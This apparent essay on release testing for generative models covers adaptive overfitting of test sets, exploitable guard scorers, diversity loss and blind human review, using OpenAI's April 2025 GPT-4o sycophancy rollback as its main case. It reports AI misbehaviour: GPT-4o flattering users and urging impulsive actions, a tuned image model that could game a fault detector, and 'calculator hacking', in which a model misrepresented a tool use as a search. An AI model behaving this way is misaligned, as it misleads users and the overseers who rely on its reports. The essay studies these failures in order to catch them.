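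The Ladder reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a step of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements, however many entries someone submits. This keeps the number of possible histories small. The error is at most on the order of

$(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$

so extra submissions matter very little. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's score became strongly biased, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance.

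A practical version sets the step at one standard error of the paired difference between the new entry and the old best. With the spread from the image example, a checkpoint scored on 400 prompts would have to beat the previous best by about 0.38 points. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because the usual theory behind it doesn't hold when entrants adapt to their scores.

The Ladder does not report falls in the score, which are what a developer watching for regressions most needs to see. If the guard score fell at five checkpoints in a row, the Ladder would return the same number five times. A stopping rule such as EvalStop, which waits for two consecutive falls, could never trigger. The Ladder is better suited to choosing between finished candidates than to monitoring a run.

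Blum and Hardt also offer some reassurance about ordinary practice. They replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were very close to the originals. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private data, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats their best one are in effect already following the Ladder.

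The protection is weaker if several people pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. Five teams in one company that query the same prompts and share their scores are much like one entrant with five accounts.

### How much information a choice uses

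Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that applies to any way of choosing. Let $\phi_i$ be candidate $i$'s measured score, $\mu_i$ its true average over all possible prompts, and $T$ the candidate that the developer chooses. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$|E[\phi_T - \mu_T]| \le \sigma\sqrt{2I(T;\phi)}$

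where $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the measured scores. It measures, in nats, how far the choice depends on the noise in those scores.

A choice among 20 checkpoints carries at most $\log 20$, or 3.0, nats of information. The bound is then $0.38 \times \sqrt{6.0}$, or 0.93 points, compared with the 0.71 calculated for independent checkpoints, and it also holds for correlated ones. It grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 8,000 fixed candidates would raise it only to 1.61 points.

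The information is often well below the maximum. If one checkpoint would win on 90% of prompt sets and the other 19 would share the rest equally, the information is 0.62 nats and the bound on the bias falls to 0.42 points. If the developer picks the winner on one set of prompts and measures it on an independent set, the choice contains no information about the second set's noise, so the bias is zero. Picking at random from the top five of the 20 lowers the bound to 0.63 points, but the developer may then end up with a worse model.

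The bound also shows why adaptation is riskier than selection. With adaptation, the count must include every candidate the developer might have produced, not just those that exist. Suppose the developer chooses one of three new settings after each of 19 checks. There are then over a billion possible final candidates, which allows up to about 21 nats of information and a bias of up to 2.5 points. The real bias could be far smaller, since much of the developer's reaction would be to real differences in quality, but counting only the 20 existing candidates no longer guarantees that it is.

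### When selection exploits the scorer's flaws

All these methods protect the estimate of $\mu$, the average *guard score* over all possible prompts. If the guard scorer overrates saturated colour, $\mu$ includes the overrating.

Suppose 20 checkpoints differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the guard scorer's error also varies between them with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of quality. The checkpoint with the highest $\mu$ is on average 2.64 points above the mean of the 20. Half of that lead, 1.32 points, is true quality, and the other half is scorer error. Testing on a million fresh prompts would still show the whole lead, because the same scorer would repeat its error. If the error's standard deviation were only 0.3 points, it would add about 0.16 points to the lead. The size of the overrating therefore depends on how much the scorer's error varies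 between checkpoints, which developers seldom know.

Selecting on the guard score still helps in this example, because the chosen checkpoint is actually better than average. But the score overstates how much better it is, which could hide a loss relative to the incumbent.

Training on a guard scorer is a much stronger form of optimisation than choosing among 20 checkpoints. Hong and colleagues first used ArtifactReward, their detector of structural faults, to monitor Janus-Pro runs trained on other rewards. Its score showed no meaningful rise in any run, which was informative because training put no direct pressure on the score. They then added ArtifactReward to the training reward and compared the results on WISE, where the language model GPT-4o judged realism and aesthetics. The table covers the seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.55 on both before tuning.

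| Original reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Prompt-match model | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Realism rose in every case, by 0.09 to 0.15 in the smaller model, and it rose clearly under HPS, where it had clearly fallen before. The aesthetic score fell in both settings that used HPS, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If GPT-4o's ratings are roughly right, moving the detector into training was clearly worthwhile.

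But a high ArtifactReward score is now weak evidence that the images have few faults. The detector got some of the diagnostic pairs wrong, and training can exploit such mistakes. The detector is also instructed to ignore deliberate artistic styles and intentional surreal elements, so a model could perhaps raise its score by making a merged body look like a surrealist painting instead of drawing two separate people. The detector's accuracy could also be much lower on images from a model trained to raise this score than on the diagnostic pairs.

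The WISE judge became the independent check. It is probably better than the detector, though both are multimodal language models and may make some of the same mistakes. Developers could also build two detectors and keep one out of training. The second detector would need little labelling, but it should use a different underlying model as well as different images.

### Remedies and their costs

Using one set of prompts for monitoring and another for the final decision is the simplest protection against luck on the prompts. In the running example, monitoring 20 checkpoints on 400 prompts takes 8,400 images, including one set from the incumbent. A final test of one candidate on 400 fresh prompts adds only 800. The split is harder to justify for a small slice, where halving the number of prompts raises each standard error by 41%. Each family of related prompts must stay on one side of the split,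 or the final prompts won't really be new.

The developer must also freeze the candidate before the final test and keep the incumbent if the candidate fails. A good candidate may fail by chance, and the developer cannot try again on the same prompts.

When no candidate is clearly best in the monitoring results, the developer can correct the final test for the number of candidates. The table shows how many prompts each test needs for 80% power, with a tolerance of 1 and no true loss.

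| Candidates in the final test | Error rate for each | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 357 |
| 5 | 1% | 579 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 767 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 984 |

The number of prompts rises slowly, but the developer must also generate images from every candidate. The developer need not split the error rate equally, and could instead give 4% to the favourite and share 1% among the others, as long as the split is fixed beforehand.

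A fixed testing order avoids the correction. The developer uses the monitoring results to rank the candidates, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Any candidate that passed before then can be released. A harmful candidate can be released only if the first harmful one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. For checkpoints from one run, it makes sense to start with the earliest, which has probably changed least, and work towards those with higher narrow scores. The 5% limit holds even if quality doesn't fall steadily along the run, but one unlucky failure near the start would rule out every later checkpoint.

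None of this protects against a flaw that the guard scorer shows on every prompt. To catch such a flaw, the final decision needs either a panel of people or a sealed scorer, meaning one that nobody has used to choose checkpoints or settings. Human votes take time, and people can share the guard scorer's biases. A sealed scorer is faster but gradually loses its independence, because each rejection gives the developer something to tune towards. Using it once per release and reporting only the verdict would slow this loss. Replacing it too often makes releases hard to compare, so developers should run both the old and new scorers on at least one release.

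### Measuring how fast a guard wears out

A direct experiment would tune one image model over many rounds. In each round, researchers would pick the best checkpoint by guard score and use the scores to choose the next round's settings. A comparison group would go through the same number of rounds, but with checkpoints and settings chosen at random. After each round, researchers would score both groups' models on the old prompts and on fresh ones, and people would compare the models' images with the incumbent's in blind votes.

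The drop in guard score from old prompts to fresh ones would show how much of the score was luck. The researchers would measure the overrating by comparing the fresh guard scores with the votes, and check whether the difference grew faster when the guard guided the choices. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in win rate between the groups would take about 1,600 independent votes per group in each round, or 32,000 in total over ten rounds. Collecting votes only after the first, third and tenth rounds would cut that total by 70% and still show whether a guard stays reliable for one release or for many. The experiment would also need repeating several times with different guards and narrow metrics, since a single sequence of tuning runs could be unusual.

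## Which kinds of damage the check can miss

A candidate can be worse than the incumbent even after passing a strict test on fresh prompts, with a guard scorer that shares none of the narrow metric's flaws. This can happen because any scorer measures only some qualities and any prompt set covers only some uses. The best-documented example is a chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

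The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. It calls this an early assessment and does not report an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

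Before release, the candidate generally scored well on fixed test sets, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

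Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a sharper warning than OpenAI does. They report, from interviews with employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the candidate's over-the-top validation and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people noticed a problem, but the metrics outweighed their concerns.

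The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. The users and conversations were new, but people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up would do so in both the training data and the test. In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

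By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began a full rollback. But the earlier version had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. A paired comparison with the March version could have shown that the April version was worse, but not that the March version was already bad.

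### Whether the added checks worked

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to try some versions on volunteers first.

The next major model improved on the new measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor on a fixed set of conversations, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These similar declines suggest the fixed set represented real use fairly well. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether a different grader produced the final results.

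Outside evidence is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every language model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. That result covers many developers, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's process. A more direct test would be a list of the candidates that the new checks blocked, with evidence on whether each should have been blocked.

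Reducing sycophancy can also cause a loss that a sycophancy score doesn't measure. Some users found GPT-5 cold. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, scored chatbots separately for sycophancy and for failing to acknowledge what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. When they instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4% of the relevant conversations, but its failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A guard scorer for sycophancy alone would have recorded only the improvement. A prompt written to address both faults reduced sycophancy failures to 24.9% without worsening acknowledgement, although the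 researchers had adjusted that prompt to suit their own scoring rules.

### Losses that an average hides

If a candidate loses 15 points on 5% of prompts and is unchanged on the rest, its average falls by only 0.75 points. If the other 95% improve by 1 point each, the average rises by 0.2 points, and the candidate looks better than the incumbent.

In the 400-prompt example, the damage would affect about 20 prompts. With no change elsewhere and a tolerance of 2 points, the candidate would pass the non-inferiority test about 92% of the time. A slice made up of just those 20 prompts would reveal the damage, since its standard error is about 1.7 points. But it is hard to know which prompts to group, and a rule that requires every slice to pass protects only the slices that somebody has defined.

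*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a milder case in Google's Gemini models. The mean sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was statistically significant, but the effect size was small, and the damage was concentrated in particular categories and model variants.

Developers can look for unplanned slices by reading the prompts with the largest drops. In the running example, paired differences have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so about 10 of 400 prompts would drop by 15 points or more by chance. With the 20 damaged prompts, about 19 would. If half of those 19 involved one subject, such as glass or hands, a developer could test that subject on fresh prompts, since some of the pattern may be luck.

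Someone still has to judge how serious a loss on one slice is. In the OpenAI card for GPT-5, the faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of disallowed content, threatening hate and sexual exploitation, while improving on others. An average across categories would have hidden these losses. Researchers read the sexual exploitation outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests for translation, which did not violate its policies, so the score alone would have exaggerated the problem.

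### Failures too rare for the sample

A check on 400 prompts may turn up no serious failures at all, such as an obscene image in response to an innocent request. To find the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence, we solve

$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05$

which gives $p \approx 0.75\%$. A convenient approximation is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of independent prompts. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 prompts without a single failure. If the scorer recognises only half of the failures, the limit for 400 prompts doubles to 1.5%.

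A rate of 0.75% can matter a great deal in a popular product. In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had sent one message a week, a 0.75% rate would have meant 3.75 million bad replies a week.

The people most at risk from a fault may also be rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 400 users has about a three in four chance of including none of them, so a check could easily miss the conversations where sycophancy is most dangerous.

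Developers can instead write prompts that make a rare failure more likely. *OpenAI's Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The new mental-health tests published with it focus on cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Developers still need representative prompts to estimate how often a failure will happen.

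### Outputs that become alike

A scorer that rates each image separately cannot detect a loss of variety, however accurate it is. Suppose the incumbent generates four different women for the prompt "a portrait of a doctor", and each picture scores 80. The candidate generates the same woman four times, and each picture scores 82. The average paired difference is +2, although a user who wants a choice now has only one picture.

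Tuning tends to cause this kind of damage even when the reward has no flaws. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that a model free to adopt any distribution maximises its expected reward by always producing the highest-scoring image for a prompt, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring image would reduce the average. Real training stops short of that extreme but moves the model towards it, as in the PickScore run of Flow-GRPO that converged on one style.

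To measure variety, developers need several images per prompt. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers $e_i$, and a program averages the distances between all the pairs:

$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$

where $K$ is the number of images and the cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. For three images with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so $D$ is 0.2. If all three were identical, $D$ would be zero.

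Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, used this measure with the DINO encoder on five images for each of 400 prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 in two ways. ReFL, the standard method, uses the tuned model for every step of generation. Their own method, ImageReFL, uses the untuned model for the early steps, which settle the composition, and the tuned model for the rest. The three middle columns show scores from preference models that were not used in this training.

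| Method | HPSv2.1 (reward) | MPS | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 37.80 | 15.50 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 0.172 |
| ImageReFL | 37.00 | 15.55 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 0.220 |

The two models tie on all three held-out scores within the paper's reported errors, but ImageReFL's images are 28% more varied by the DINO measure. People who saw a row of images from each model chose ImageReFL as the more diverse 74% of the time, but as the more attractive only 45.9% of the time. A developer who had asked only about attractiveness would have slightly favoured the less varied model.

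The diversity score gives one number per prompt, so developers can compute paired differences and set a tolerance as they would for quality. It needs a separate set of images, because one image per prompt leaves no pairs of images to compare. Five images for each of 100 prompts would give 1,000 pairs from each model.

A higher diversity score isn't always an improvement, since a model that ruins one image in five also makes its images less alike. Jena and colleagues therefore compare the tuned model with the original. They generate 50 images for each of 40 prompts and calculate recall, the share of the original model's images that fall within the range of the tuned model's. Recall drops if variety shrinks, but also if the tuned model moves to a new style that people prefer. Their spectral distance isn't affected by such a shift, because it compares only how widely the two sets of images spread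 out. But it squares the differences in spread, so it increases whether variety falls or rises, and developers need to check the direction separately.

Images for different prompts can also become alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 800 prompts for each of four properties: people's identity, artistic style, layout, and tonal qualities such as exposure. The prompts explicitly specify different values of each property, and a separate measure for each property shows how much the images vary. A model might still vary the poses for a single portrait prompt while giving every painter's style the same glossy finish. This test could detect that problem, which five images from one prompt would not reveal.

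### Prompts that differ from real use

All the confidence intervals so far describe prompts like those in the held-out set. If people use the model differently, the average change can have the wrong sign. Suppose a candidate loses 10 points on requests for personal advice and gains 1 point on everything else. If advice makes up 2% of the held-out prompts, the held-out average rises by 0.78 points, but if it makes up 20% of real use, the average there falls by 1.2 points. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

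One remedy is to test on recent conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing personal identifiers and the last reply from conversations with the current model, then having the candidate model write a new reply. Automatic graders then estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release. OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, using conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

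Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would give an estimate of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were around a factor of 10. Failure to reproduce the real environment, such as web searches, caused most of the error, and changes in what users asked caused less. That is fairly reassuring about changes in user requests between similar models, though a new feature or a sudden change in the user base could make this source of error larger.

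The method also helps find faults that nobody has listed. In a retrospective test, an automated search of the new replies would have found "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so the test had only one case. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

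Developers without their own traffic can use public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Still, some failures will appear only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes using reasoning models to find them from users' responses. Releasing a candidate to a small share of users first would limit the damage from these failures.

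### Faults that build up over a conversation

A test that ends after one reply can miss a fault that depends on earlier turns in the conversation. Serious errors also become more likely over a long conversation, even when the risk per reply is constant. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, a conversation with 50 replies has a 64% chance of at least one.

The risk may also rise as the conversation goes on. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model play a user who sent five messages, adapting each one to the chatbot's last reply. Of the sycophancy failures that their automatic judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. This figure partly reflects the design, because the researchers selected difficult scenarios and instructed the simulated users to press their case over several turns. But real users also repeat themselves and push back, and a test with one message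 per conversation would have missed most of these failures.

Replaying old conversations only partly fills this gap. The candidate model replies to messages that the user wrote to the old model, so the test doesn't show how the candidate's flattery would have changed the user's next message. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. That may hold for the behaviours it tracked but not for sycophancy, where the user's reaction is a large part of the problem.

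### Whether reviewers should be able to block a release

In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers were right and the measurements were misleading. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automatic tests and A/B tests outweigh the testers' judgment. People who read outputs freely can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI now says it will block launches on qualitative evidence.

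Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains why it is hard to give testers a veto in practice. Researchers are used to improving numbers, strange behaviour is common in new models, and it is difficult to say what feels wrong. A tester who says that a model feels off gives the developer nothing to reproduce. GPT-4o is also a single case, which people remember because the testers were right. To judge a veto, we would need to know how often testers had the same feeling about models that turned out to be fine.

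Suppose 5 updates in 100 are harmful, and testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the others. If testers had an absolute veto, they would block 4 harmful updates and 19 good ones, so only 17% of their objections would be correct.

But an objection could instead delay the release until a more careful test confirms or rejects it. If that test confirmed the problem in 90% of the harmful updates and 5% of the good ones, the process would block 3.6 harmful updates and about one good one. The developer would have to run 23 extra tests, which is a modest amount of work if each takes a few days. This seems better than either a veto or the choice OpenAI made in April 2025, provided that the release actually waits for the result.

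Human judgements also need checking. In the *FIGS* study, two people's sycophancy ratings had an agreement score of about 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI found that people and an automatic grader agreed about factual errors 75% of the time. After reading the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people.

### Making human review paired and blind

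The developer first turns the objection into a claim that other people can test, such as "the candidate praises weak business plans more than the incumbent does". The developer then collects new prompts on that subject and has both models answer each one. Reviewers read the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They should not be the people who raised the objection.

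The reviewers should also not be the users who wrote the prompts. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Someone judging a reply that praises a stranger's business plan has less reason to enjoy the praise.

If reviewers find the candidate more flattering in 120 of 200 independent pairs, that is 60%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 67%. This would be good evidence for the objection, and anyone could check it by reading the pairs. Before the review starts, the developer should decide how many pairs to use and what result would block the release. Including a few pairs in which both answers come from the incumbent would show whether reviewers favour one side of the screen.

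Reviewers need a different format to catch some faults. To judge variety, they can compare rows of images, as Sorokin and colleagues did, with the rows in random order and a separate question about diversity. To catch faults that build up slowly, each reviewer can talk to both models for an hour, with the models given neutral names and half of the reviewers starting on each. Blinding will sometimes fail because a reviewer may recognise a model by its style, so it helps to ask reviewers at the end to guess which model was the new one.

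Each reviewer should also say whether either output is unacceptable on its own. If both models flatter the user equally, the comparison ends in a tie, and a developer whose existing model resembled the March version of GPT-4o would conclude that nothing was wrong.
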